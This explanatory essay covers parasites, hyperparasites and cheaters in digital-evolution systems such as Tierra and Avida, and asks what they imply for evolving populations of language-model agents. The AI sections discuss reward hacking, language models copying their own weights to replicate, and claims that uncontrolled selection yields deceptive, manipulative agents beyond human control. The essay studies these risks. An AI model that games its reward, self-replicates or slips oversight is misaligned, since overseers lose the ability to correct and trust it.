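# Parasites, cheaters and loophole-finding in digital evolution, and what they teach about populations of language-model agents

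## What is digital evolution, and what counts as a parasite or a cheat in it?

Digital evolution is the copying, variation and selection of programs or data inside a computer. Biologists use it to run evolution experiments that would be harder to do in nature, and engineers use it to search for designs. A program that copies itself and competes with others for processor time and memory is called a digital organism. The biologist Thomas Ray described the best-known early world of such organisms, Tierra, in 1991. Tierra inspired a group at Caltech to create another, Avida, in 1993.

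Tierra, Avida and related systems produced behaviour that their builders had not written in. Some programs evolved to live off other programs, some took the benefits of cooperation and gave nothing back, and some prospered by exploiting flaws in the simulator or the test. Researchers have now begun to copy, alter and discard language-model agents, much as those systems did with programs. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so that it can act over many steps. People learned from the older systems about building environments, closing loopholes and open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new organisms or behaviours without settling down. How much of this carries over to populations of language-model agents, and where does the comparison fail?

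### The conditions for evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) takes three requirements for evolution from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: replication, variation, and differential success, meaning that some variants leave more copies than others. Anything that meets these requirements will evolve, even without genes or cells, and a short computer program can meet them.

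A computer's memory is like a long row of numbered cells. A program is a stretch of those cells, and each cell holds one instruction, a small operation such as adding one to a number or copying the contents of one cell into another. The instruction pointer is the number of the cell whose instruction comes next. The processor executes that instruction and moves the pointer to the next cell, unless the instruction is a jump, which sends the pointer somewhere else. A program's processor time is the number of these steps it gets.

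A self-copying program needs few instructions. It finds the memory addresses where it begins and ends, and calculates its length from the difference. It reserves a free stretch of memory of that length and copies itself there in a loop, one instruction at a time. Then it executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy its own instruction pointer. The program that Ray (1991) wrote to start off Tierra, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, does this in 80 instructions, 48 of which only mark places in the code. The ancestor in most Avida experiments has only 20 instructions, according to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* (Adami). An organism's sequence of instructions is its genome, which it passes to its offspring.

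Replication is then in place, and Ray supplied the variation by making the copying unreliable. His system flips a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, which for an 80-instruction program works out at an error in roughly one copy out of 12 to 31. (It also flips stray bits anywhere in memory, at a lower rate.)

Differential success results from limited space. Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions. The descendants of one ancestor fill 80% of it after about 400,000 steps, when they number about 375. From then on, a routine that Ray named the reaper frees space by removing organisms, mostly the old and the error-prone. The ancestor takes 813 steps for each copy after its first. If a mutant takes only 739, and we ignore deaths, then by the time each organism has had about 8,130 steps, the ancestor's line has doubled ten times and numbers 1,024, while the mutant's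 has doubled eleven times and numbers 2,048 without anyone selecting it.

Evolution also requires copying errors that pass to the next generation. A language model with access to its own files could copy its weights, the numbers set by training, and start a second instance. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that such a model replicates but cannot evolve, because the copy is exact and selection has nothing to act on. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, accepts that variation, heredity and selection are enough for a limited kind of evolution but argues that open-ended evolution needs more.

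### Who decides which programs reproduce

Horse breeders mate the fastest horses. An engineer can breed programs in the same way by writing an explicit fitness function, a score that decides which programs reproduce. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, an engineer wants to improve the controller of a legged robot. The score is the distance the robot walks before it falls. The software copies the controllers that went furthest, alters the copies and tests them. The controllers cannot copy anything themselves. Hintze makes the same point with bus timetables, which people often improve this way though nobody would call them alive.

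Tierra has no such score. Fitness there is implicit, and consists of an organism's success at getting copied under Tierra's rules and among its neighbours. Ray thought this difference decisive. He argued that when the simulator does the copying, its author has already settled what counts as success, whereas organisms that copy themselves can find ways of succeeding that the author never considered.

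The two arrangements overlap. In Avida the organisms copy themselves, as in Tierra, but Adami and his colleagues also grant extra processor time to any organism that reads numbers from its surroundings and performs one of 78 logical operations on them. The experimenters do not choose which organisms reproduce, but they do set the rewards, and the population evolves towards the rewarded operations.

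Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry draw a similar contrast for AI safety in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection comes from an open environment and control erodes. They claim that in ecosystem conditions selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. How well the record of digital evolution supports this strong claim depends a good deal on how those terms are defined.

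### Parasites, hyperparasites and cheaters

In digital evolution, a parasite is an organism that reproduces by using the code or processor time of another organism, called the host. Tierra's classic parasite, for instance, is a 45-instruction program that lacks the code for copying and runs a neighbour's instead. A hyperparasite exploits parasites. Tierra's hyperparasites captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

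A cheater benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. Evolutionary biologists use "cooperation" in a narrow sense. *The evolution of cheating in viruses* (Leeks, West and Ghoul, 2021) defines a trait as cooperative only if it raises another individual's reproductive success and evolved at least partly for that reason, which excludes help that is purely a by-product. In the paper's standard example, some bacteria release molecules that bind iron when it is scarce, and any nearby cell can then take up the iron. A mutant that makes none of these molecules saves the resources needed to make them and still gets the iron.

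The arithmetic behind this is the public goods game. In one version, four players can each put one unit into a pot, which is then tripled and shared equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each player gets back three units, a gain of two. If one player withholds, everyone gets 2.25 units, so the cheater gains 2.25 and the others gain 1.25. If nobody contributes, nobody gains anything. Each player does better by withholding, whatever the others do, but a group of contributors does better than a group of cheaters.

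Leeks and colleagues also describe a laboratory test for cheaters. A cheater must do worse than the cooperator when each is grown alone, but better than the cooperator when the two are grown together. The cooperator must also do worse in the mixture than alone.

They treat cheating as a special form of parasitism, and the two can be hard to tell apart. A Tierran parasite runs its host's copying code just as the host does, much as a defective virus uses the copying enzyme of an intact virus in the same cell, and Leeks and colleagues call the defective virus a cheat. But "parasite" is the safer word for the Tierran program, because Ray wrote the copying code so that the ancestor could copy itself, and there is no sign that the code's usefulness to neighbours helped to keep it in the population. Tierra did later produce cheaters in the full sense, after some organisms had come to depend on passing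 control to one another.

All of these words describe effects, so "cheating" in this literature does not imply bad faith. A program of 45 instructions has no plans, and neither does a virus. Leeks and colleagues stress that the players in a public goods game don't have to make decisions; they only have to be able to evolve to contribute different amounts. This is easier to forget with language-model agents, because an agent can write out a plan to deceive somebody. Whether it has done so is a separate question from whether it has a cheater's effect on the others.

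### Exploiting others and exploiting the world

A loophole exploit is a way to score or reproduce well by using a flaw in the simulator or the test instead of doing what the designer intended. For example, a rounding error in the simulated physics could fling the legged robot across the floor. The robot would record an excellent distance without walking, and the software would breed from its controller. Lehman and colleagues collected many real cases, and sort those of this type into misspecified fitness functions, where the score measures something other than what the experimenter wanted, and bugs that evolution exposed. Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when a system earns its specified reward without doing the intended task.

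Exploiting a flaw in a simulator differs from parasitism and cheating, though people often group them together. A flaw in a physics simulator stays the same until a programmer repairs it, which ends the exploit. Hosts, however, evolve in response to parasites. Mutants that resist the parasite leave more offspring, and then parasites that get round the resistance do. Biologists call this evolution of organisms in response to each other coevolution. Ray observed that Tierra's physical environment was very simple and mostly favoured organisms that copied themselves with less processor time, while much of the evolution he saw consisted of organisms exploiting one another.

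Parasitism also does not require a bug in the simulator. Ray's rules forbid an organism to write over another's memory but allow it to read and execute what is there, so the Tierran parasite did not break any rules.

### How language-model agents could form an evolving population

A language-model agent has several parts that can be copied separately: the prompt that holds its instructions, the notes it keeps in memory, its tools and surrounding code, and the model's weights. If people or programs copy any of these with changes, and keep or drop the copies based on their results, the process meets the conditions for evolution.

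*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) did this with prompts. Twenty agents, all running on the same model but with different system prompts, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit, so an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, would go bankrupt in the fifth round. The researchers removed bankrupt agents and made each replacement by having a language model rewrite a successful agent's prompt. They also ran a control without money, in which they removed two random agents every round. The control keeps replication and variation but removes differential success, so it shows how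 far prompts drift merely because a language model keeps rewriting them.

In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The agents did not know the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have decided to stop trying. For this reason, Pilgrim and colleagues do not call the collapse reward hacking. They attribute it to prompts that produce short answers also producing wrong ones. They also describe the selection as arising from the market, with no specified fitness function, but they wrote the rule that replacements descend only from the five most profitable survivors. That makes their market closer to Avida than to Tierra.

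Other parts of an agent can also be copied. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that breeds agents by an explicit score. Its agents modify their own code, evaluate the variants and keep the successful ones. Human users can also do the copying. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 people who run AI assistants, and the less successful users tend to adopt the AI model and instructions of the more successful.

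Hintze made the language model itself reproduce. His genome is a 1,791-byte program that trains a small new language model to recite the program's own text. That recitation, including any errors, becomes the genome of the next generation. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 offspring were exact copies, and none of the altered ones could reproduce, because nearly any change breaks the code. After Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, an error that changed "ever" to "evs." appeared in all 20 of the mutant's offspring, so changes can be inherited. The models had at most about 1.2 million parameters, though, and he judges that reproducing by training offspring would currently take too many resources for a large model.

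Lo and Zhao point out that the organisms of Tierra mutate blindly, whereas an agent can pass on what it learns, and can generate several altered versions of itself and keep the best. In their mathematical model, both abilities speed up adaptation if learning works well enough. But if the agent judges its versions against the wrong target, trying more of them only brings it to the wrong behaviour sooner. The model reduces a lineage's whole behaviour to the probability of choosing one of two actions, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

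In the experiments with prompts and tiny models, researchers built the cycle of copying and discarding on purpose. Whether such cycles will arise by themselves is disputed. Boudry's commentary on the *Evolvable AI* paper agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be a grave threat, but argues that the paper overstates how close it is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective prevention. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators ask whether each deployment already contains a working evolutionary loop, and says that nobody has yet explained how to measure that.

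## How did parasites arise in Tierra, and what followed?

Parasites appeared in Tierra the first time Ray ran it. *Artificial life*, by the journalist Steven Levy (1992), dates that run to 3 January 1990. Ray, a rain-forest biologist at the University of Delaware, had written a single organism, mostly to test the simulator. "I never had to write another creature," he told Levy. Researchers at Los Alamos had told him that mutations would probably bring such a system to a halt and that he should expect years of work.

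Most of Ray's design went into the world around the organism, and the parasite is hard to understand without that world's rules.

### The rules of Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Ray first planned to let his organisms evolve in the memory of a real computer, cut off from all others. Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer, whom he visited at Los Alamos, suggested using a simulated computer instead, with a machine language that works nowhere else, so that any organism that got out would be a harmless string of data.

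The imaginary computer also let Ray choose a language whose programs could survive mutation. Almost any random change breaks a program in ordinary machine code. One reason is that the instructions contain numbers, such as the exact address a jump goes to, which makes the number of possible instructions enormous. Ray took the numbers out, as he explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1992). Tierra's language has 32 instructions, one for each pattern of five bits, so flipping a bit always produces another valid instruction. A program that needs the number four has to build it by setting a value to one and doubling it twice.

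Tierra's jump instructions don't use numeric addresses, so they need another way to specify a destination. Ray's solution, template addressing, came from biology, where two molecules meet because their surfaces fit, although neither stores the other's location. Two of the 32 instructions, written here as 0 and 1, do nothing when executed and serve only as markers. If a jump is followed by 0001, Tierra searches outwards from the jump for the nearest 1110, the same pattern with each 0 and 1 swapped. Execution continues from the end of that pattern. If there is no match within a set distance, generally 200 to 400 cells, the jump does nothing and counts as an error. The search can continue past the boundary of the organism that started it.

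Memory protection does not stop an organism from running its neighbours' code, because it restricts only writing. Each organism has sole permission to write in the block of cells where it was born and in a second block, which it can reserve for an offspring. The search distance is two to five times the length of the ancestor, the program Ray started with, so when memory is full, every organism can reach its neighbours' code.

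Each organism has its own simulated processor, with an instruction pointer, four registers (slots that hold one number each) and a stack, where the program can store numbers for later. Organisms in a circular queue take short turns to run, and the experimenter sets how long the turns are. With equal turns, short programs have an advantage because they need fewer steps to copy themselves. If turns grow in proportion to the organism's length, this advantage disappears. Ray studied the ecology of parasites in detail only under settings that favour short programs.

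The reaper has its own queue, which newborn organisms join at the bottom. Whenever memory is more than about 80% full, the reaper kills the organism at the top. An organism moves up one place when it causes an error, unless the one ahead of it has caused more errors. It moves down one place when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions. The reaper frees a dead organism's memory but leaves the code there, so a search can still match the code until something overwrites it.

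Stray bit flips occur in memory about once every 10,000 steps, and they eventually destroy any organism that the reaper does not kill. Instructions also occasionally go wrong, so that one that should add one to a number adds two, or nothing.

### How the ancestor copies itself

The ancestor has 80 instructions, numbered 0 to 79. Instructions 0 to 3 form the pattern 1111, which marks the beginning. Instructions 75 to 78 form the pattern 1110, which marks the end, and instruction 79 is a filler that separates the organism from whatever comes next in memory.

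To measure itself, the program searches backwards for 1111 and forwards for 1110, and obtains a length of 80. After reserving that much space for its offspring, it calls its copy procedure. A call jumps to the procedure and saves the return address on the processor's stack, so that an instruction at the end of the procedure can send the pointer back there.

The copy procedure starts at instruction 40 with the pattern 1100. Its loop takes ten steps for each instruction copied. After the procedure returns, the program executes the divide instruction and goes straight back to reserving space for the next offspring. It measures itself only once, so its first copy takes 839 steps and later ones take 813.

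The copy procedure takes the starting address, destination and length from the registers of whichever processor is running it, so it works the same way regardless of whose genome it is copying.

### One flipped bit

Instruction 42 is the third digit of the 1100 that marks the copy procedure. If its lowest bit flips, the digit changes from 0 to 1 and the pattern becomes 1110, the same pattern that marks the end of the organism.

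An organism born with this mutation searches forwards for the 1110 that marks its end, but the nearest one is in the middle of its body, at instructions 40 to 43. The search returns the next address, 44. The program adds one for the filler instruction, subtracts its starting address, and gets a length of 45. It then reserves 45 cells and copies only instructions 0 to 44 into them.

Ray's listing of the code implies, though he does not say so, that the mutant can reproduce only if a neighbour's copy procedure is within range. The mutant has lost its only 1100, so its call to the copy procedure has nothing to match inside its own body. The borrowing therefore starts one generation before the organism Ray called the parasite.

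The 45-instruction offspring can measure itself, reserve memory, call the copy procedure and divide, but it has no copy procedure of its own. It ends with 1110 and one further instruction, which now serves as the filler. When it measures itself it gets 45 again, so the next generation inherits the same defect. Ray named it 45aaa, for its length and the order in which genomes of that length appeared.

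The parasite 45aaa cannot reproduce alone. If an ancestor is nearby, the parasite's call matches the 1100 in the ancestor's body, and its pointer moves there. The parasite's processor then runs the ancestor's copying code. Because its registers hold the parasite's address and length, the code copies the parasite. When the procedure ends, the pointer returns to the parasite, which divides.

The host loses neither code nor processor time to the parasite. Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article in a University of Delaware magazine, quotes Ray comparing the parasite to a person who reads your newspaper over your shoulder. The parasite harms the host only by competing for space, which it does well. At ten steps per instruction, a parasite takes about 460 steps to copy, against the ancestor's 813, so with equal turns it makes about seven copies while the ancestor makes four. It also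 takes up little more than half as much memory.

The mutation is to be expected. The ancestor's genome has 400 bits, and at Ray's error rates any given bit flips in one of every 5,000 to 12,500 copies. The population makes that many copies in roughly 4 to 10 million steps, and stray bit flips in memory shorten the wait. This agrees well with Ray's report that parasites typically begin to appear within the first few million steps, on a laptop that executed about 12 million steps an hour.

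### Resistant hosts and a longer parasite

Hosts 79 instructions long dominated some evolving populations for long periods. Parasites kept appearing in these populations and failing. To find out why, Ray took particular genomes from his records and placed them together in fresh memories.

| Organism tested | Neighbours | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 45aaa | none | cannot reproduce |
| 45aaa | the 80-instruction ancestor | both persist in a stable cycle |
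| 45aaa | 79aab, a resistant host | reproduces a little, then dies out |
| 51aaa to 51aan, fourteen genomes | 79aab | none can invade |
| 51aao | 79aab | both persist in a stable cycle |

The successful 51aao is a direct descendant of 45aaa in which seven instructions of unknown origin replaced instruction 39. Ray concluded that 51aao had evolved some way around the hosts' resistance, but he did not identify the mechanism or explain how the hosts resisted.

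The ancestor's copy procedure saves three registers to the stack when it begins and restores them when it ends, so the processor still holds its owner's address and length afterward. Levy's explanation is that immune hosts stopped providing this information. A parasite that used their code lost its own location and size and could not reproduce again, while the host recovered its own address and length by measuring itself after every copy. The later parasites then also acquired the ability to measure themselves again.

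This defence would work, and it fits how the ancestor's code is built. But Levy adds that it made the hosts longer, whereas the resistant hosts Ray tested are one instruction shorter than the ancestor. Either Levy was describing other hosts or he simplified, so his explanation of how the hosts resisted parasites is plausible but unconfirmed, even though Ray's tests show that some did.

### Hyperparasites

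Ray could explain the next development from the code. In *hyper-parasites*, Ray (1996) points out that a parasite is vulnerable because its processor goes wherever the borrowed code sends it.

His example is 80gai, which is as long as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. Two changes let it take over a parasite's processor. First, its copy procedure jumps straight to 80gai's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the caller, so a visiting parasite's instruction pointer never returns to the parasite's code. Second, 80gai measures itself again after each copy, which puts its own address and length into the registers of whichever processor is running the code. A parasite's processor therefore produces copies of 80gai from then on.

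Levy describes the hyperparasite as constantly checking for parasites and attacking when it detects one, but the mechanism Ray describes doesn't require detection. The same instructions run on every processor that enters them, and they are only slightly wasteful on the hyperparasite's own processor. The ancestor takes 26 extra steps on its first copy because it measures itself, so repeating the measurement for every copy adds about 3% more steps.

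If Levy is right about the immune hosts, they already measured themselves after every copy, and would have needed only a jump that keeps the parasite's instruction pointer in their own code to become hyperparasites. The evolutionary path from immune host to hyperparasite would then be short, though Ray does not trace it.

Ray (1996), in *Ecological Evolution*, names information and processor time as the two valuable resources that digital organisms can exploit in each other. The parasite borrows information, and the hyperparasite takes processor time. In *Digital Darwinism* he compares the hyperparasite to a neighbour who rewires your electricity supply to another house and leaves you with the bill. A hyperparasite that has captured a second processor can produce two offspring at once.

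Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction without harming themselves, because they have a complete copy procedure and, unlike the parasites, can reproduce without their victims.

### Groups and cheaters

After the parasites disappeared, memory contained almost nothing but closely related hyperparasites. Ray thinks this uniformity allowed cooperation to evolve, because an organism's neighbours were very likely to carry the same code.

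The cooperators he describes are 61 instructions long. Like other hyperparasites, they measure themselves after each copy, so the pointer has to jump back to the measuring code at the start of the genome. In these organisms, however, the template for that jump is at the end of the genome. If organism A is just before organism B in memory, then when B finishes a copy, its jump matches the template in A's tail. The pointer lands there, runs off the end of A without executing anything important, and enters the measuring code at the beginning of B. Without a similar neighbour just before it, an organism's jump goes wrong and it cannot reproduce.

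This arrangement saved space. The social organisms are 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because their templates have three digits instead of four. Three digits allow only eight patterns instead of sixteen, but one template can serve two purposes when neighbours catch each other's jumps. Ray believes that selection for smaller size drove the change.

Then a 27-instruction cheater, 27aab, appeared in the gap. If it lies between A and B, B's pointer runs off the end of A and into the cheater. The cheater loads its own address and length into the registers, then passes the pointer to B at a point beyond B's measuring code. B therefore never corrects these values, and its processor copies the cheater. According to the Delaware magazine, the cheater does not give the pointer back, but in Ray's diagram the pointer does return to B, with the wrong values in the registers.

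Ray told Levy that the hyperparasites had wiped out the parasites at around 550 million steps, and that he had not expected to see any again because the defence seemed "ironclad". The defence worked against organisms that entered a hyperparasite's code from outside. But the social organisms sent their pointers through other organisms' memory as a normal part of reproducing, so an intruder could exploit them just by being in a pointer's path.

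The sequence from the first parasites to the cheaters took about a billion steps. That is three and a half days of computing on the laptop, or about 17 hours on the larger machines Ray used for long runs.

### Experiments on ecology

Ray also ran experiments in Tierra in which he chose the starting organisms and set the mutation rate to zero, so that only their numbers would change. Unexpectedly, parasites scrambled genomes even without mutations, apparently because their searches match dead or half-copied code as readily as living code, so he had to add a rule that organisms must breed true. Levy reports a run without that rule in which hosts and parasites still diversified, even with random bit flips and copying errors switched off.

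When ancestors and 45aaa ran together, the two populations rose and fell in turn. Parasites multiply faster and crowd out the hosts. As hosts become scarce, most parasites no longer have a host's copy procedure within range. Their calls fail, and each failure counts as an error that moves them up the reaper's queue. After the parasites die off, the hosts recover. Ray recognised these as the cycles that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had derived mathematically in the 1920s for predators and prey, where prey multiply more slowly when there are more predators, and predators multiply faster when there are more prey. In Tierra, though, the hosts decline because they run out of room, not because they are eaten.

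Russell Standish's *Tierra's missing neutrality* (2004) gives the same account of the shortage of hosts, which he reached while studying an unrelated puzzle in his own Tierra runs. Some mutations are neutral, meaning they change the code but not what it does. Because most other mutations are harmful, neutral ones should be over-represented among offspring that survive to reproduce. Standish recorded every genome in runs of about a billion steps, more than 350,000 genomes, and found that neutral mutations were under-represented. He argues that a parasite that does nothing new must compete for hosts that established parasites already occupy, and often has none within reach. He checked this in a separate model with simulated RNA molecules as hosts and parasites, and neutral mutations again became rare among the parasites. He did not test it by removing the parasites from Tierra.

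Ray's best-known ecological experiment tested how parasites affect diversity. He had already paired hosts of different lengths and found that a 79-instruction host coexisted with hosts of 80 or 81 instructions but drove a 93-instruction host extinct after about 6 million steps. He then put hosts of 20 different sizes into one memory, and after 30 million steps only the eight smallest remained. When he repeated the experiment with the parasite 45aaa added, 16 sizes remained after 30 million steps.

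Ray told Levy that a predator doubles the diversity of such a community. The 16 sizes include the parasite, so the comparison is between eight host sizes without parasites and 15 with them, which is still a large difference. Ray suggested that the parasites held down the dominant competitor and so kept it from excluding the weaker ones, as a keystone predator does in nature.

A later dissertation, *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation*, gives a reason for caution about this explanation. It introduced into Tierra a hand-written predator that lives on its prey's processor time. The prey types coexisted stably when predators took disproportionately more of the common type, but not when they took each type in proportion to its numbers. Ray's parasite is a different kind of enemy, and he did not measure whether it harmed the more common hosts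 disproportionately, so his result is suggestive but its cause is open.

Ray also tested cooperation by cutting the ancestor's program into two overlapping pieces, of 46 and 64 instructions, neither of which could reproduce alone. Together they both reproduced, each using code that the other had, and formed a stable partnership. The ability to run a neighbour's code can therefore lead to cooperation as well as parasitism. Ray did not know whether such a partnership had ever evolved in Tierra without his help.

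### What Ray designed and what he did not

Ray's largest claim for Tierra is that its organisms invent their own fitness functions. He supported it with a scheme by the theorist Peter Cariani, who distinguished several kinds of emergence, meaning ways in which a system can depart from its observer's model of it. The most demanding kind requires new criteria of selection, and Ray argued that Tierra produces them. At first, selection favors only efficient copying under the rules of the two queues. After a parasite appears, selection also favors resistance to parasites, and later the ability to get around that resistance. Ray compared this to algae that need only turn sunlight into new cells until some variant begins to engulf the others. From then on, algae that avoid being eaten do better, although the sunlight has not changed.

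The tests in the table above support Ray's main point. The same 45 instructions fail in an empty memory, succeed beside the ancestor and soon die out beside 79aab. No score Ray could have written for the genome alone would capture that. "Invent their own fitness functions" is still a generous description, because Ray concedes in the same chapter that fitness always comes down to leaving more copies than others do, and that never changed in Tierra. The organisms changed which programs were good at it, because they were part of one another's surroundings.

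Ray also influenced the outcome more than some of his remarks suggest. He told the Delaware magazine that beyond the organisms' ability to reproduce and evolve, he had defined only the "physics and chemistry" of their universe. But he chose to let organisms execute each other's code and to let template searches cross their boundaries, and he gave short programs an advantage by setting equal turns. The ancestor program he wrote kept its copying code in a separate procedure with its own label, which made that code easy to borrow. Ray acknowledged that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions, including parasitism, are possible.

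So Ray had knowingly made parasitism possible, but he had not written a parasite or any reward for being one. He said afterwards that he had no idea Tierra would produce so many types. His account is convincing because nobody would design a parasite by mislabelling the copy procedure as the end of the body, and because the cheater sits in the gap between two cooperators, exploiting an arrangement that did not exist when Ray wrote the rules.

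### How much the runs support

The evidence for the first parasite is very strong. Anyone can follow the 80 instructions and check that the flipped bit gives a length of 45, and parasites appear regularly in Ray's reports, Levy's account and Standish's later runs. Levy writes that the main effects kept recurring after the first run, with parasites appearing within a few million steps and an arms race following.

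The evidence for the later stages is weaker. Ray gives one example genome each for the hyperparasites, the social organisms and the cheaters, and explains how its code works, which shows that such organisms evolved at least once. He does not say in how many runs they evolved, or how often the stages came in this order. His catalogue from several days of running contains 29,275 genomes, of which 191 are 45 instructions long, the length of the original parasite. Only one is 61 instructions long, the length of the social organisms, and none is as short as the cheater. Different settings could explain some of this, since the catalogue also includes genomes of more than 23,000 instructions. Still, parasites appear to have been routine, and the later stages may have been unusual.

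The records are also less complete than Ray believed. He wrote that the saved genomes made it possible to reconstruct the entire family tree. When Standish tried to draw family trees from Tierra's data, he got loops and disconnected fragments, because the program reused the names of genomes too rare to save. This doesn't necessarily affect Ray's examples, because he read their code directly, but it weakens any claim about which organism descended from which.

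The diversity result is even weaker evidence, since Ray reports only one community with parasites and one without. Tierra's mutations and misfires are random, and his paired hosts sometimes behaved chaotically even with mutation switched off. A few repeats would have shown how much of the gap between eight and 15 sizes was due to chance.

The words "parasite" and "cheater" fit the mechanisms described here quite closely, but it is harder to tell whether they cover what was most distinctive about the organisms. Ray was an ecologist, and he remarked that he saw in Tierra what an ecologist knows and that biologists with other training would probably see other things. He also examined only a small fraction of the genomes his runs produced.

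Ray wrote that he did not know which of Tierra's features were essential to its evolution and which were incidental. He had tried one instruction set and one ancestor, and they worked on the first attempt, so he had no failures to compare them with.

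## Which features of a digital world let parasites arise?

Ray had no failed design to compare with Tierra, but other researchers built digital worlds with different rules, and parasites did not appear in all of them. The worlds differ mainly in how much of one another organisms can use and in what does the copying.

### Avida's separate memories

Tierra's organisms can run code anywhere in a common memory, whereas each organism in Avida has its own memory. Avida's world is a set of cells, often in a grid, and each cell holds at most one organism with its simulated processor. When an organism divides, Avida puts the offspring in another cell, and any organism already there dies. This replacement limits the population, as the reaper does in Tierra.

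Avida gives organisms extra processor time for performing logical operations such as NOT or AND, which also changes which programs win. Suppose two organisms each need 400 steps to make a copy, and one evolves code for an operation that doubles its processor time. With the extra code it needs 500 steps per copy, but it still makes eight copies in the time the other makes five. Longer programs can therefore win in Avida, whereas Tierra favours short ones when every program gets equal turns.

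Tierra's parasites reproduce by running a neighbour's copying code, which is impossible when each organism has a separate memory. In Avida, an organism's instruction pointer stays within its own memory, so an organism that loses its copying code to a mutation is sterile. Organisms can still harm each other by taking each other's cells.

Researchers have nevertheless used Avida to study parasites, by adding them. In *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011) built the parasites and a mechanism for infection, then introduced the parasites into a running population. Popular accounts often wrongly imply that these parasites evolved from Avida's hosts, as Tierra's did.

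Each run began with a host of 320 instructions that could copy itself and perform NOT. After 3,000 updates (each organism executes 30 instructions per update on average), the researchers exposed 400 of the world's 14,400 cells to a parasite of 80 instructions that could also only copy itself and perform NOT. They had padded both genomes with instructions that do nothing, leaving room for useful ones to evolve.

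The parasite copies its own code, as a host does, but instead of dividing, it executes an "inject" instruction, which tries to put the offspring into the organism in a randomly chosen cell. The infection succeeds only if the parasite performs at least one logical operation that the host also performs. The new parasite then runs inside the host as a second thread, a separate sequence of steps on the same processor. In most of the experiments, it took each of the host's processor steps with probability 0.8.

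Hosts and parasites could evolve which operations they performed. In these experiments a host must perform some operation to take up the resource it needs to reproduce, so it can't escape parasites by performing none. Instead, it has to lose NOT and acquire another operation, which the parasite can then acquire too. The researchers also gave the organisms no instruction for creating threads, because a host could otherwise have kept parasites out more easily by filling the second slot itself.

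Hosts and parasites coevolved under these rules, but the researchers supplied the parasitic way of life. Zaman and colleagues note that it also differs from the one that evolved in Tierra. Avida's parasites take processor time from their hosts, which makes them more like Tierra's hyperparasites.

### Barricelli's numbers

Digital parasites are decades older than Tierra. Nils Aall Barricelli was running evolution experiments on a computer in John von Neumann's group in Princeton by the spring of 1953 (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, *Digital Genesis*, 2015). His 1954 report on them is available in English translation as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026).

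Barricelli's organisms are patterns of whole numbers in a row of squares and contain no instructions. The computer works out each new row from the one before. A number n moves n squares to the right, or to the left if it is negative. If it lands below a square that held a different number m, the computer also places a second n in the new row, m squares from where the first one started. For example, if a 5 has a −3 five squares to its right, the 5 lands below the −3, and a second 5 appears three squares to the left of the original position. If two different numbers land on the same square, the square stays empty or receives a new number, depending on the mutation rule.

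A number can therefore reproduce only when different numbers are present. Barricelli wanted this dependence. He argued that mutation and selection alone could never turn a single number into anything more complex, and that complexity began when simple replicators formed partnerships.

In one experiment in *Numerical testing of evolution theories*, Barricelli (1962) tossed coins to fill a row of 80 squares with 1, −1 and blanks. Within 100 generations, several patterns that could reproduce had formed. One of them, the sequence 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, blank, lost its numbers one by one when he placed it in an empty row. When he placed it beside a simpler pattern of 1 and −1, it reproduced normally and slowly destroyed its neighbour. He called it a parasite, and the word fits well enough because it can reproduce only by using the numbers that make up the host's genome.

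Barricelli described parasitism as very common and one of the major difficulties in his experiments. Often a parasite destroyed its host species and then died out too. In his larger runs, with 512 squares, a new mutation rule sometimes left the whole row disorganised, and he suspected that the last surviving organism had been a parasite that starved. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) replicates his one-dimensional worlds and lists parasitism among his findings, adding that the host may survive or die.

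In Barricelli's world, the computer copied the numbers by applying a fixed rule to every square, rather than the numbers copying themselves. Parasites still arose, because the rule made each number's reproduction depend on its neighbours. This complicates Ray's view that self-copying organisms are what allow evolution to surprise a simulator's author.

### Worlds that begin with random code

Tierra and Avida start with a hand-written ancestor, so Tierra's parasites might be partly due to Ray's programming style. Systems in which replicators arise from random code don't have this problem.

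Steen Rasmussen and colleagues' Coreworld (1990) ran many programs at once in one shared memory, where each operation used up a local supply of energy. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports that replicators of only two instructions often took over. They used MOV to copy and SPL to start another process. When Rasmussen's group added a longer working replicator, it did not take over, and its own copying errors eventually drove it extinct. The paper's account of Coreworld mentions no parasites.

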